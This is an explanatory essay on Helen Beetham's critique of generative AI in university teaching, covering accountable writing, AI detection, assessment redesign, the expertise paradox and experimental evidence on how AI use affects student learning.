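# Helen Beetham's critique of generative AI in university teaching and assessment

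## Who Helen Beetham is and how her position developed from 2023 to 2026

Helen Beetham is a British researcher, lecturer and consultant in digital education. Since 2023 she has argued, mainly in her newsletter Imperfect Offerings, against how quickly universities are adopting generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or other media on request. OpenAI released the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022. Within months students were using it for their assignments, and universities had to decide what to forbid, what to teach and what to buy.

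Beetham's critique has three main parts. She argues that student writing matters because someone is responsible for it. She also argues that using generative AI well takes expertise, which learners may never acquire if they rely on the tools too early. Finally, she thinks that universities which rebuild their work around these products are handing part of their purpose to the companies that sell them. She developed these arguments over time. In 2023 she was mostly giving advice about assignments, and by mid-2025 she was asking whether education could accommodate the AI industry at all.

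### Career

Beetham studied AI in the 1980s and has worked in education technology since the 1990s, she told Vidal in *AI Can Fail You, and You Need to Understand How*, an interview for the education software company Avallain. The AI she studied was symbolic. In *On language, language models and writing*, she recalls that researchers hoped to write down the grammatical rules that connect form to meaning, and expected that machines would then be able to use language. The rules never worked well enough, and funders and researchers turned to statistical models of very large collections of text. She thinks this shift ended the field's attempt to understand language as a way of making and communicating meaning, a criticism she repeats throughout her later writing.

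According to Berliner Gazette's profile *Helen Beetham*, she took a leading role from 2004 in programmes at Jisc, the body that supports digital technology in UK universities and colleges. Her Digital Capabilities framework, which describes what people need to be able to do with digital technology, is widely used in UK universities and beyond, and she contributed to the European Union's equivalent for educators. She and Rhona Sharpe edited *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*, a standard text now in its third edition. Her slides for a June 2024 keynote at Oxford, *University learning in an age of ‘artificial intelligence’* (2024), give her affiliation as the University of Manchester.

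She has also had doubts about the kind of framework that made her name. In *Lenses of Literacies*, an episode of the podcast The Tao of WAO from about autumn 2023, she worried that institutions turn such frameworks into checklists, when staff and students need time to talk about technology with people from other disciplines. Her planned book, *Teaching Critical Subjects in the Digital University*, is about developing that kind of awareness of technology through subject teaching. The Berliner Gazette profile describes her as completing it. The biography printed with Vidal's interview does not list it among her publications, so it had probably not appeared by early 2026.

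### Language models and the people who refine them

Much of Beetham's case depends on how chatbots are made. Each chatbot uses a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia) and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical values until the model predicts the next token well. The system answers a request by repeating that prediction, adding one token at a time. A model in this raw state is of little use and will "spit out bile and nonsense", as Beetham put it in *Writing as academic practice in an time of Generative AI* (2023), a talk at University College London. So companies pay people to label, rate, reject and rewrite its outputs, and developers use those judgements to adjust the model. Beetham calls this data work and reported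 that some workers earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Engineers then add rules of behaviour, and can use conversations with users to train later models.

From this she concludes that language models are "platforms for coordinating linguistic labour". This labour includes the work of data workers, well-paid engineers, users, and the writers whose books and web pages went into the training data. On this view, when a chatbot gives a good lesson plan, the credit belongs largely to the teachers whose plans and corrections went into the system.

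In 2025 Beetham extended the point to "reasoning" models, which produce intermediate steps before answering. *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* describes data workers rating a model's explanations and writing sample explanations for it to learn from. This is accurate but omits the automated trial and error that developers have increasingly relied on since 2024, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. People still write many of those problems and build the checks, but some of the resulting skill does not come from imitating human examples or pleasing human raters.

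### 2023: questions for students to ask

Beetham's founding essay, *On language, language models and writing*, dates from about April 2023. She wrote that students were already using the tools and that universities "can't and shouldn't" try to stop them. She compared the chatbot to the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that made computers easy for ordinary people to use, and expected a similar leap in convenience and in compulsive use. She worried about the illusion of a speaker. People know that a desktop icon is only a picture, but they find it much harder to remember that no one is behind a chatbot's fluent first-person sentences. She asked universities to keep pointing this out, whether they restricted or encouraged the tools. By that autumn she was saying that a ban was obviously ridiculous because every student was using ChatGPT.

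In a follow-up that spring, *Student assignments in a time of language modelling*, Beetham turned to teaching practice and recommended two responses. One was accountable writing, her term for work whose author holds a position, addresses readers and takes responsibility for the words. The other was critical digital literacy, the ability to use a technology and also to question how it works, who made it and whose interests it serves.

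In 2023, Beetham argued that critical use should mean more than checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes, which was what most people recommending it meant. She wrote that models were "improving fast" and that any crib sheet on spotting their errors would be out of date before the semester ended. Students who only test the product on its own terms also do unpaid work for its maker, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to learn from how people used it. She wanted students to ask what the business model is, who profits, who is exploited, and what would happen to human writing if everyone wrote this way. On *Lenses of Literacies* she described the same idea as a series of widening circles. A student starts as a user (does this work for me?), then thinks as a producer, and then looks at the technology as a non-user, a builder or an investor. She conceded that the outer circles are the hardest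 to teach, and thought they had to develop from the subject a student had chosen.

### March 2024: five ways of talking about AI

Beetham then applied this questioning to academics' own language. In *How not to talk about AI in education*, an article for the London School of Economics' higher education blog, Beetham (2024) picked out five habits of speech that, in her view, repeat the industry's claims.

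Beetham prefers to call AI a "socio-technical project" that particular people promote and fund, with consequences for education that need examining. Although people talk about AI as a specific technology, the official EU and OECD definition covers everything from rule-based programs to ChatGPT, and one review of AI in education even counted timetabling systems.

They also describe it as intelligence. Beetham objects that the idea of a single, measurable mental capacity has historical ties to eugenics and segregation. Educators prefer to speak of students' different capacities, and she argues that they should be just as wary of the word "intelligence" when it describes software. The idea's history of misuse is not in doubt, but her statement that it has "been discredited for decades" is too strong, since many psychologists still work with a general factor in test scores.

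When people call AI a collaborator, Beetham answers that the showcase examples, such as predicting protein structures, combine human expertise with data modelling in a specialised workflow, and that the chatbot's "I" is a design feature. She asks instead how a language model reorganises the textual work that people do, and she points to the journal *Nature*, which refuses to credit such tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper.

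Beetham responds similarly to the idea of AI as a model of the world. She argues that language models refer to digital content, and that the useful question is how students build their own understanding and what, if anything, a chatbot could add to it. She last addresses AI as the future of work, a story she finds both fantastical and fatalistic. She wants universities to discuss who gains and who loses from automation, and to remember that workers' protests and students' own ambitions also shape what happens. In her view, teaching and assessment need other values besides speed and productivity.

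Some of the article's factual claims are now out of date. Beetham denied that AI had any general problem-solving ability that transfers easily between fields, and she expected language models to rearrange existing content without producing new knowledge. General-purpose models now do demanding work in many fields and have proved theorems that mathematicians had not yet proved. The article's argument about authorship still holds, because producing a correct proof does not make a system answerable to anyone.

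Doug Belshaw, a friend and fellow writer on digital literacy, discussed the article on his site Thought Shrapnel (2024) and admitted that he tends to use AI as a collaborator. He felt able to do so because he hoped he had a reasonable idea of what it can and cannot do. Many first-year students lack that understanding, and Beetham's later worry about novices starts roughly from this problem.

### 2025: from the user to the institution

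Around early 2025, in the Pondering AI podcast episode *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham*, Beetham told host Kimberly Nevala that educators had reached a "two-tribes moment". Some saw transformational possibilities, while others, including Beetham, had tried the tools and found them brittle. She also said her position had changed over the previous year. Companies were building AI into every platform, and she was in a long email exchange with one of them, trying to opt out. A student can hardly be "ethical, responsible, and critical" about a system that runs in the background whether she wants it or not, so Beetham shifted responsibility from individual users to universities, governments and AI companies. She wanted universities to provide spaces with different rules, as they had done with social media, and to experiment with their own small and medium-sized open models.

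This was a change of emphasis for Beetham, who had spent two decades on what individuals should know. In April 2025 she told a South African audience that calls for fairness and ethical use can become meaningless without structural power, as Universities South Africa's *Who owns AI?* (2025) reported. A month later, in *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, she praised the aims of UNESCO's AI competency frameworks but thought the frameworks put an unfair burden on teachers and learners. Her own proposals were for educators to repurpose, rebuild and refuse. They should repurpose AI where possible, for example through small, publicly owned models that meet local needs. They should rebuild archives, assessments and learning spaces that do not depend on data systems. They should refuse harmful systems, as well as partnerships with the AI industry and investments in it. The sociologist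 Mark Carrigan singled out the constructive part for praise in *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education* (2025), where he reproduced her list of things to repurpose.

Beetham had published her strongest criticism of AI by 10 July 2025, when Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, linked to it in his newsletter, OLDaily. *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* asks whether there is any middle ground between the AI project and the values of teaching and scholarship. Downes (2025) objected that hyper-capitalism might be hostile to human values, but AI itself was neutral. Beetham had left some room for this objection by criticising AI "at least in its current" commercial form. A case against a publicly owned model would therefore need a separate argument.

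Her view of the technology's prospects had also changed. In 2023 she had warned teachers that models were improving too fast to rely on error-spotting, but by now she thought progress had stalled, and she still thought so when Vidal interviewed her. Her earlier view was correct, as models improved greatly through 2025 and 2026.

She published less after that summer. Beetham's *imperfect offerings podcast* ran from January to July 2025. In the last episode, she and Belshaw asked whether "AI literacy" is a useful term, and disagreed about several things. Reletter's *imperfect offerings*, a directory entry from about June 2026, records 52 issues of the newsletter. The latest was then ten months old and was critical of the British government's plans for AI in public services.

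### The uses she accepts

The Avallain interview, probably from early 2026, is therefore the best guide to her recent position. Avallain sells AI tools to publishers and schools, which might have encouraged a softer tone, but she said that the large AI companies want "AI instead of education". She still accepted, in her comments to Vidal, that generative AI can serve good educational ends, as any material can in the hands of a dedicated educator.

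In most of her examples, students study the technology itself. She has had them query the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, and learn basic machine-learning algorithms. She gives them chat logs and asks whether the user is prompting the chatbot or the chatbot is prompting the user. For three years she has had classes generate teaching images from a prompt in OpenAI's materials, then compare the results with pictures that educators made or chose. She always finds the generated images terrible, and working out why teaches students something about teaching. In the latest year, some students objected to generating images at all, on environmental grounds.

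Beetham accepts specialist research uses outside the classroom. She told Pondering AI that scientists and digital humanities scholars have long used probabilistic methods to find patterns in data, and that people with an established artistic or professional practice may find new uses for AI tools. She also sees gains in accessibility when students turn material into a form that suits them, but she fears that institutions will stop paying for accessible design because "learners are doing it with AI".

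She is much more sceptical about students using generative AI alone in their own study time. In her experience, the students who use it most thoughtfully are also the most worried about losing skills, and she would like their help in designing assessments. She does not believe that good examples or lectures on integrity will be enough for other students, and she compares the tools' appeal to that of fast food.

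## Student writing, assessment and academic integrity

Beetham's argument about student writing starts from accountability. In January 2023, *Nature* refused on those grounds to credit AI tools as authors. The International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, by contrast told students to credit the software in their text and list it in the bibliography. Beetham sided with *Nature* and objected that the International Baccalaureate's approach treated a chatbot as "more like a writer than a typewriter".

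### Answering for words

From the journal's rule she built a general argument about education:

1. Writing is an act, and its author answers for it.
2. A language model cannot answer for anything, because it has no body, no community and nothing at stake.
3. Universities set writing tasks to develop people who can answer for what they write.
4. So a generated text does not do the work of an assignment, however good it is.

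Beetham's view of writing comes from philosophers who explain language by what people do with it. Ludwig Wittgenstein treated language as a means of coordinating social activity, and J. L. Austin studied the acts, such as promising, that people perform by speaking. Beetham adds that because lying often benefits the liar, words could become useful only among people who held one another to them. Writing separated words from the speaker's body, and societies developed signatures, copyright and rules of referencing to tie a text to someone again. A language model has only the text. If a reader's shelf falls down, the person who wrote the instructions for putting it up is responsible, but a model cannot suffer any consequences from what it writes. Beetham considers this a limit in principle that better engineering will not remove.

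Beetham's talk *Writing as academic practice in an time of Generative AI* lists what students gain from writing. They decide what matters in a long course of reading, practise methods of argument, and find a position among other people's. Teachers set essays for these benefits rather than for the finished text.

The conclusion depends more on this educational purpose than on anything about machines. Suppose a student pays a graduate to write the essay. The graduate has a body, a community and a reputation, and could defend every sentence, yet the student gains nothing from the essay. Beetham therefore does not need to prove that no future system could be accountable. Stephen Downes similarly wrote in his note on Beetham's first essay that people would still have a use for writing even if AI systems wrote perfectly.

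A harder case is the student who generates an essay, checks it, agrees with it and signs it. *Nature* doesn't allow AI tools to be listed as authors but lets researchers use them in preparing a paper, so its rule gives no reason to object. The student has a body, a community and a degree to lose, and can answer for the essay as a minister answers for a speech written by someone else.

Beetham can still object here, but she has to ask for more than a signature, because people sometimes take responsibility for a text they cannot defend. In *Whose ethics?*, a set of replies to questions after a talk in December 2023, she describes asking students who have used generated text clumsily whether they could produce the passage differently, in a way that convinces her they understand it. A well-read student might pass that test with an essay she did not write. She would then be accountable for it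 by any ordinary standard, and the remaining complaint would be that she had missed the practice of writing it. Experiments on learning would be needed to show how much missing that practice sets her back.

The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* describes two students. One dictates sophisticated ideas to an AI tool, which phrases and organises them. The other takes ideas, arguments and sources from the tool uncritically and rewrites them in her own voice. Accountability seems to favour the student who dictated, although a machine did much of the phrasing. Beetham cannot say this as plainly, because she doubts that anyone can separate ideas from language. She criticised the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society, for treating polishing and paraphrase as trivial uses that authors need not mention. Yet in *Whose ethics?* she suggests that students might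 use a model to rephrase, expand or restyle a text. Her position is easier to defend if it is about who did the thinking rather than where the sentences came from.

### The pull towards a norm

Beetham also criticises what models write. In 2023 she called them "normative" because they amplify the writing that dominates the internet, which comes from people who are disproportionately wealthy, English-speaking, white and male. She told Pondering AI that such systems "converge on a norm". By the time she spoke to Vidal, the flattening of style and meaning worried her more than factual errors did. She described students reducing rich teaching materials to five bullet points, then expanding those into five predictable paragraphs. She also finds students more reluctant to say what they think, because a safe answer is now always available.

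Beetham's criticism that generated writing keeps to the norm applies to a model's default output. Developers can adjust a model to choose less common words, as Beetham explained in her 2023 talk, and a user can ask for an unusual approach. But the user has to know that such approaches exist, and Beetham worries about learners who do not yet know the range. This criticism is also separate from her main argument, because even a brilliant and eccentric generated essay would leave open whether the student could answer for it.

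### Passing

Beetham concedes that some student writing, "perhaps a lot", is hardly more accountable than a chatbot's. Students often write only to pass, by which she means producing text that a reader will accept as work of a certain kind. The marker then certifies that it is academic writing.

Her essay on the Turing test grew out of this idea. In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Beetham argues that the rules favour the machine's view of things from the start. Only text counts, so the person must compete in a form that a computer can handle, and the result looks objective although it rests on one judge's experience and prejudices. She links the test to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who in the same decade encouraged schools to treat learning as behaviour that teachers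 shape through rewards. A marker with nothing but an essay to go on is in the judge's position. If students see that marker as a capricious obstacle between them and a degree they have paid for, it makes sense for them to recruit a machine. (Beetham later treated standardised education as a stage of "pre-automation", which makes work ready for machines.)

The University of Manchester's *An Essay in Seconds* (2025) describes an experiment that closely fits Beetham's account. The writer had ChatGPT produce a science essay, and did not need to understand the concepts or read the references beyond checking the citation format. The writer concluded that ChatGPT had not cheated and had "simply played by the rules we've laid down".

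The concession narrows Beetham's argument. Universities may intend essays to develop accountable people, but if an essay only ever tested whether a student could produce something acceptable, the student loses little by generating it. Beetham accepts that the assignment is then at fault, and adds that teachers have resisted the pressures behind such assignments at least as much as they have gone along with them.

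### What the human writer does

Downes has said that he "routinely" disagrees with Beetham and values her for it. Responding to her 2023 talk, he agreed that assignments exist to teach students to think and communicate. He thought she explained well how a model composes text but was much less clear about how a person does, because she discussed the purposes of writing and left out the mental process behind it. He asked whether that process is really so different from the machine's, and whether the answer shows how to teach.

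Beetham has a good reply to Downes on accountability, which does not depend on how people produce text. If psychologists discovered that people also compose by predicting the next word, a person who made a promise in writing would still have to keep it. But Downes is right about teaching. To decide which parts of writing a student can safely hand over, a tutor needs to know whether the student develops through choosing the claim, finding the words or revising them. Beetham names many valuable activities but gives no way of ranking them.

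He pressed a related objection in a later interview, *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*. When Panke put to him the common view that students learn by writing, he denied that everyone does. He said that he finishes his own thinking before he writes, and does much of it while talking. Beetham can accommodate this fairly easily, since she counts work in other media as "writing" and people can answer for a talk or a design. But the objection weakens any case for the long essay as the normal way to develop a mind.

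### The assignments she proposes

In spring 2023 Beetham described several kinds of assignment that would make students accountable for their work. Some require students to take a position and justify it. The position can be on a method, a professional situation or a set of data, so students need not disclose personal matters, which would expose some of them more than others.

Others make writing a community activity. First-year students might build definitions together and share annotated references, while final-year students might agree criteria for good writing, comment on one another's drafts and receive marks for their contributions. Tutors can give marks or feedback on plans, drafts and reflections as well as on the finished text. Presentations, vivas (spoken examinations) and writing sprints let students speak or write in person outside formal exams. Students can also write for real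 readers about a real problem, using evidence they have gathered themselves, and ask what the piece should make those readers think or do.

All of this takes teaching time, and Beetham complained that advocates of AI rarely mention it. Tutors have to negotiate topics, suggest reading, comment on work in progress and then grade long pieces that have little in common. For a class of 250, a fifteen-minute conversation with each student takes more than sixty hours. Generative AI has also made ordinary marking slower for conscientious teachers, who used to tell themselves they were reading a student's work and now have to work out which parts the student wrote. Beetham described this to Vidal as a workload crisis.

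Universities have begun to try similar designs. Wonkhe's *Generative AI exposes longstanding flaws in the use of essay assessments* recommends spoken reflection and "process-folios", which document how a student reached the final text. It argues that the institutional rules preventing such changes are often more imagined than real. That may be true, but relaxing the rules would not provide the time these designs require. At the University of Sydney, Glen McGillivray has first-year theatre students prepare for a major essay by brainstorming with generative AI in two tutorials and testing the ideas with tutors and peers. Other Sydney courses ask students to explain how and why they used an AI agent. A chatbot can write that explanation too, so the tutorial discussion is probably better evidence.

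### Would models "always be bad at" them?

Beetham argued that these designs centre on aspects of writing that models "will always be bad at", so students would gain little by using them. She said a chatbot could argue for and against a position and write in the first person, but was very bad at connecting the two.

There was some evidence for this. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, by the linguist Ken Hyland, draws on five studies that compared ChatGPT's essays with students'. ChatGPT did well on fluency and coherence but less well on stance, engagement with the reader and rhetorical depth, which is roughly where Beetham expected it to fail. But these findings are about particular models, so they cannot show that AI will always have these weaknesses. Current models can hold a position through a long essay and answer objections to it. They can also work from interview notes or local data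 that a student uploads, which removes much of the protection Beetham saw in evidence missing from the training data.

The forecast has therefore proved wrong about text, and it was an odd one for her to make, since she warned in the same essay that models were improving fast. Her argument of principle does not depend on it, because a model that writes a superb defence of a position still has no position of its own to lose. In practice, though, a take-home essay written from a standpoint is no safer than any other take-home essay. Vivas and live writing are safer because a teacher is present while the student does the work. Beetham came close to saying this in the Vidal interview, where she observed that any standard teachers settle on can become a prompt.

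### Detection

Many universities hoped software would spare them from redesigning assessments. In 2023 Turnitin, the leading supplier of plagiarism-checking software, added an AI detector to its platform. After a late intervention by the bodies that represent them, UK universities switched it off en masse until they could see better testing and more transparency. Beetham wondered at the time whether this was a turning point in universities' relations with technology companies or only "a pause for breath".

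*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of human markers. The researchers created accounts for 33 invented students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to the at-home exams of five psychology modules. Some exams asked for short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers used standard prompts and did not edit the output. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the scripts. On average, the generated work scored about half a grade boundary higher than the work of real students.

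The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is far behind current models. It covered one department, and only three scripts came from a final-year module. It tested the kind of assessment that Beetham had already called passing, and none of her alternatives. Still, it established that a good unsupervised script was poor evidence that a student knew anything.

AI detection software sometimes works, but a university cannot know how far to trust its result in a particular case. Turnitin at first claimed to catch 97% of ChatGPT's writing with fewer than one false alarm in 100, but Scarfe and colleagues report that it later acknowledged different results in real-world use. Even the original claim would allow nearly 100 false alarms among 10,000 honest essays. *Catching the wrong students*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, cites a Stanford study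 in which seven detectors misclassified more than 61% of essays by non-native English speakers but almost none by native speakers. A second HEPI article, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, is more cautious. It reports that vendors dispute such findings and that error rates in broader evaluations vary widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, though they are worst for students who learned English later.

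The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* concludes that neither machines nor expert educators can reliably identify generated text. A lecturer at Surrey wrote in Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* that students had clearly used AI in most essays in some areas, although the university had pulled only about 40 of roughly 900 pieces of work for misconduct earlier in the year. The lecturer may well be right, but markers rarely find out when they have mistaken a generated essay for an honest one.

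### Whose problem is it?

By the end of 2023, Beetham had concluded that universities are "lying to students" if they claim to detect AI reliably, and that they ask students to lie in return if they tell them not to use it. She argued that policing also leads students to spend time and money making their work look human, and turns a relationship that should support learning into an arms race. She opposed both a ban on chatbots and unreasonable demands that students account for their private use of them. She preferred open, low-stakes conversations about students' own writing, but acknowledged that these are harder to arrange with large classes.

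Her most important claim is that teachers use essays as proxies for learning, and that if those proxies stop being reliable, finding better ones is "on us". Downes thought these replies "pretty reasonable". Crawford (2026) argued similarly in an editorial that generative AI had exposed how fragile universities' evidence of individual learning already was.

The remark about asking students to lie is too sweeping. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, so a total ban would indeed lead nearly all of them to lie. But only 12% put generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. A narrower rule against submitting generated text as one's own would match what most students say they do, and a rule can be fair even when a university cannot catch everyone who breaks it. Beetham's own argument also requires some honesty from students,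 since nobody can take responsibility for words while misleading the reader about where they came from. She allows for this, but rejects relying on students' integrity alone. By the time of the Vidal interview, she was telling her students that she would not fail them for using AI, "but AI can fail you".

### Ignoring how the work is done

Downes would stop asking whether students used AI. Under what he calls "AI-agnosticism", teachers set genuine tasks and judge how well students accomplish them, however they do it. He suggested to Panke that students could test whether a local river is safe to swim in, raise money for a cause, or design a video game about the importance of bees. He makes an exception when the source itself matters, as with a letter from a relative. In those cases, he wants people to be open about using AI.

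Downes's approach is close in practice to Beetham's assignments for real readers, and both would give up on detecting AI use. They disagree about what the result is for. Suppose a student has an AI agent design the river test, interpret the samples and write the report, and the report is correct. The report serves the swimmers well, and Downes has little reason to mark the student down. For Beetham, the report matters only as a sign that the student has learned to do such work, and here that sign is false. Downes partly anticipates this difficulty when he says teachers can see students learning as they go and can assess whether they used AI wisely. But a teacher who watches for that is no longer indifferent to how the work gets done, and will need as many hours with each student as Beetham's assignments require.

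## Whether generative AI deskills students and teachers

Beetham wants students to do the difficult parts of an assignment themselves, because she thinks people become good at things only by doing them. Using generative AI well takes expertise, but using it can stop learners from acquiring that expertise, a problem she calls the expertise paradox.

She explained it on Pondering AI by starting with people who already write or code for a living. They can see which shortcuts are safe, notice when the output goes wrong and think of new uses for the tool. Beginners cannot do this, and often do not know which part of a task will teach them something. The argument has five steps:

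1. People become experts through repeated practice, with feedback and without a high cost for failing.
2. Using generative AI well takes expertise, because the user has to choose suitable tasks and judge the results.
3. Novices do not have that judgement yet.
4. A tool that produces expert-looking work lets them finish a task without the practice.
5. So novices who rely on the tool may never learn to use it well.

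Other writers have made similar arguments. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2025) used nearly the same name for the problem in *The GenAI and Expertise Paradox*. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that understanding comes from "productive struggle", and that if people learn less early in their careers, too few may eventually have the judgement that senior work requires.

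Beetham takes her view of expertise from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. As Beetham summarises him, the knowledge people can write down is only part of expertise. Experts also have bodily routines, remembered cases, a feel for situations and trained senses that notice different things. Dreyfus used this to argue that AI researchers had misunderstood expertise. Beetham also uses it to explain how students learn. Her explanation does not depend on his argument about AI, because a student would still need practice to become an expert even if a machine could become one without a body or a past. In her essay *After Expertise*, Beetham says there are shortcuts to sounding like an expert but "no good shortcuts to being one".

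### Could students learn to check instead of write?

In 2023, the International Baccalaureate's head of assessment argued that if AI can write an essay at the touch of a button, pupils should learn to judge whether the essay is any good, and that this skill will matter far more than writing one. Beetham asked how students would recognise good writing if they did not write. She thought they would also struggle to see what context an essay had missed if they had never written from a context of their own. In her view, although good writers are usually good critics, people do not become good writers through criticism alone.

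A student who checks an essay has to know what the evidence supports and which objections the writer left out. People can judge some things without knowing how to make them, as when a diner who cannot cook tastes that a soup is too salty, but judging an essay takes more knowledge than that. In *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI*, Lin and Sohail want researchers to learn several skills for working with AI, including "critical discernment". They also warn that uncritical reliance on AI can erode the expertise behind such skills, so their proposal adds to practice in the subject and cannot replace it.

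### Losing a skill, never gaining it and handing it over

Beetham told Vidal that even experts' skills deteriorate when they use AI persistently. Some evidence from outside education supports this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, showed signs of lost skill after using AI routinely. However, the endoscopists' software highlights suspicious tissue on a screen, which is quite different from writing an essay on request.

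The expertise paradox is mainly about people who never gain the skill. Queen Mary University of London's *The great deskilling dilemma* gives the example of doctors, who need professional judgement and develop it by seeing a great many patients. Trainees may not develop it if AI makes the first interpretation of each case. Beetham has the same worry about junior staff whose routine tasks now go to AI. Unlike experts whose skills have declined, novices can't remember doing better.

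People also hand tasks to tools without much harm. Mishra gives the usual examples of phone numbers, which few people now memorise, and calculators, which let students concentrate on mathematical ideas. Beetham accepts that handing over mental work is natural, and even calls it one definition of culture, but she thinks it is "never entirely safe" because people come to depend on whoever controls the tool.

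Beetham does not explain how a teacher should decide which tasks students can hand over to AI. One reasonable test is whether students need the skill to check the tool's work or to learn something harder. They don't need to memorise phone numbers for either purpose, but a student who cannot summarise an article will find it hard to tell whether a generated summary is fair, and harder still to compare twenty articles in a dissertation.

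### What the experiments found

Beetham told Vidal, citing "paper after research paper", that people who do substantial work with generative AI, such as writing or coding, do not learn to do it themselves, or at least not in the way earlier learners did. She added that they remember little and do badly in exams.

Several experiments support her. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than their peers in an exam without AI, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

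Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them knew, and gave only some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which is finding and fixing faults in code. The debugging result supports Beetham's reply to the International Baccalaureate, because people need that skill to check what an AI system has written.

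The result is more convincing because it came from researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. But Anthropic also reports that the participants who learned more while using the assistant asked follow-up questions and requested explanations, or wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts.

Contractor and Reyes found gains in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. They chose at random which students could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. The students had up to 35 minutes, and those allowed AI could use ordinary ChatGPT with no tutoring instructions. Everyone then took a test without AI, and almost everyone returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

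Students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later. Each gain was 0.27 standard deviations, about a quarter of what the study session added for students without AI. More of the AI group broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the gain on that test. The AI group's essays were no more alike than the other group's, which also counts against Beetham's worry that AI makes everyone write the same way.

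The researchers then read the chat logs. About half of the AI users had mainly asked for explanations, while a third had the chatbot do the work. Those who had the chatbot do the work produced much better essays at first, by 0.54 standard deviations, but a week later the advantage had gone. Those who asked for explanations kept more of their gains in the tests. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so some of this difference may be due to the kind of student who asks for explanations.

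A small British experiment is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Student Performance in Academic Writing*, Baines, Patrao and colleagues (2026) had 21 students write two essays on brain science in one session, one with ChatGPT and one without, with 25 minutes for each. The essays written with ChatGPT averaged 61 marks and the others 38. According to the abstract, students who used ChatGPT first also did better on their later unaided essay, but the analysis does not show this. The researchers compared the gap between each student's two marks, which was wider for those who used ChatGPT first (31 marks against 15). That wider gap could come from a weaker unaided essay or a stronger ChatGPT essay. The researchers conclude that students took no knowledge from the AI into the second essay, which gives Beetham a little support.

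The same marks also count against her claim, made to Vidal, that generated work looks like expertise to students but less so to assessors. The markers did not know which essays involved ChatGPT, yet they gave those essays far higher marks, even though 14 of the 21 students had pasted in its answers and then edited them.

Beetham's phrase "paper after research paper" therefore describes only part of the evidence. When Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, the average effect of AI on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. AI often reduced learning where it could do the practice for the learner and improved it where it acted as a coach. In one experiment, an AI tutor that used the course text raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a more pessimistic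 summary, in which AI repeatedly improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability flat or lower. However, it does not treat the evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Her claim about memory is also too general. The Middlebury gains lasted a week, but Dolan's *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (2026) describes another experiment in which people who had studied with AI remembered less some weeks later.

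### Which uses fit her claim

Beetham's argument is strongest when students have AI do what the task was supposed to teach them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks and lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that a chatbot had done it. Easy access to AI may make this more common. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

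Her distinction between experts and novices also has some support. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. Practice that looked more AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Beetham would expect this pattern, although the records cannot establish that AI caused the difference.

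An experiment on cover letters challenges Beetham's assumption that learners lose out whenever they skip practice. Contractor and Reyes report that people who had practised with an AI tool wrote better letters without it a day later, but people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved just as much. Beetham agrees that students learn from examples, but thinks the examples should be written by people so that students see how varied and messy writing is. That is a good reason to use human examples in an essay course, but cover letters follow a formula, and a generated example seems to teach it well enough.

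The positive results may not hold in ordinary courses. At Middlebury, students spent about the same time studying with or without AI because they were in a laboratory with little else to do. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner. The quarter of students with the lowest earlier grades or admissions test scores also gained almost nothing, and Beetham worries most about these students.

### Teachers' time and skill

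Beetham makes a similar argument about teachers, for whom deskilling also means losing control over skilled work. She told Pondering AI that companies can make money from education only if their products replace teachers, make their work less skilled or make them work faster. In nearly 30 years in education technology, she had rarely seen promises to save teachers' time lead to anything except pressure to teach more students more quickly.

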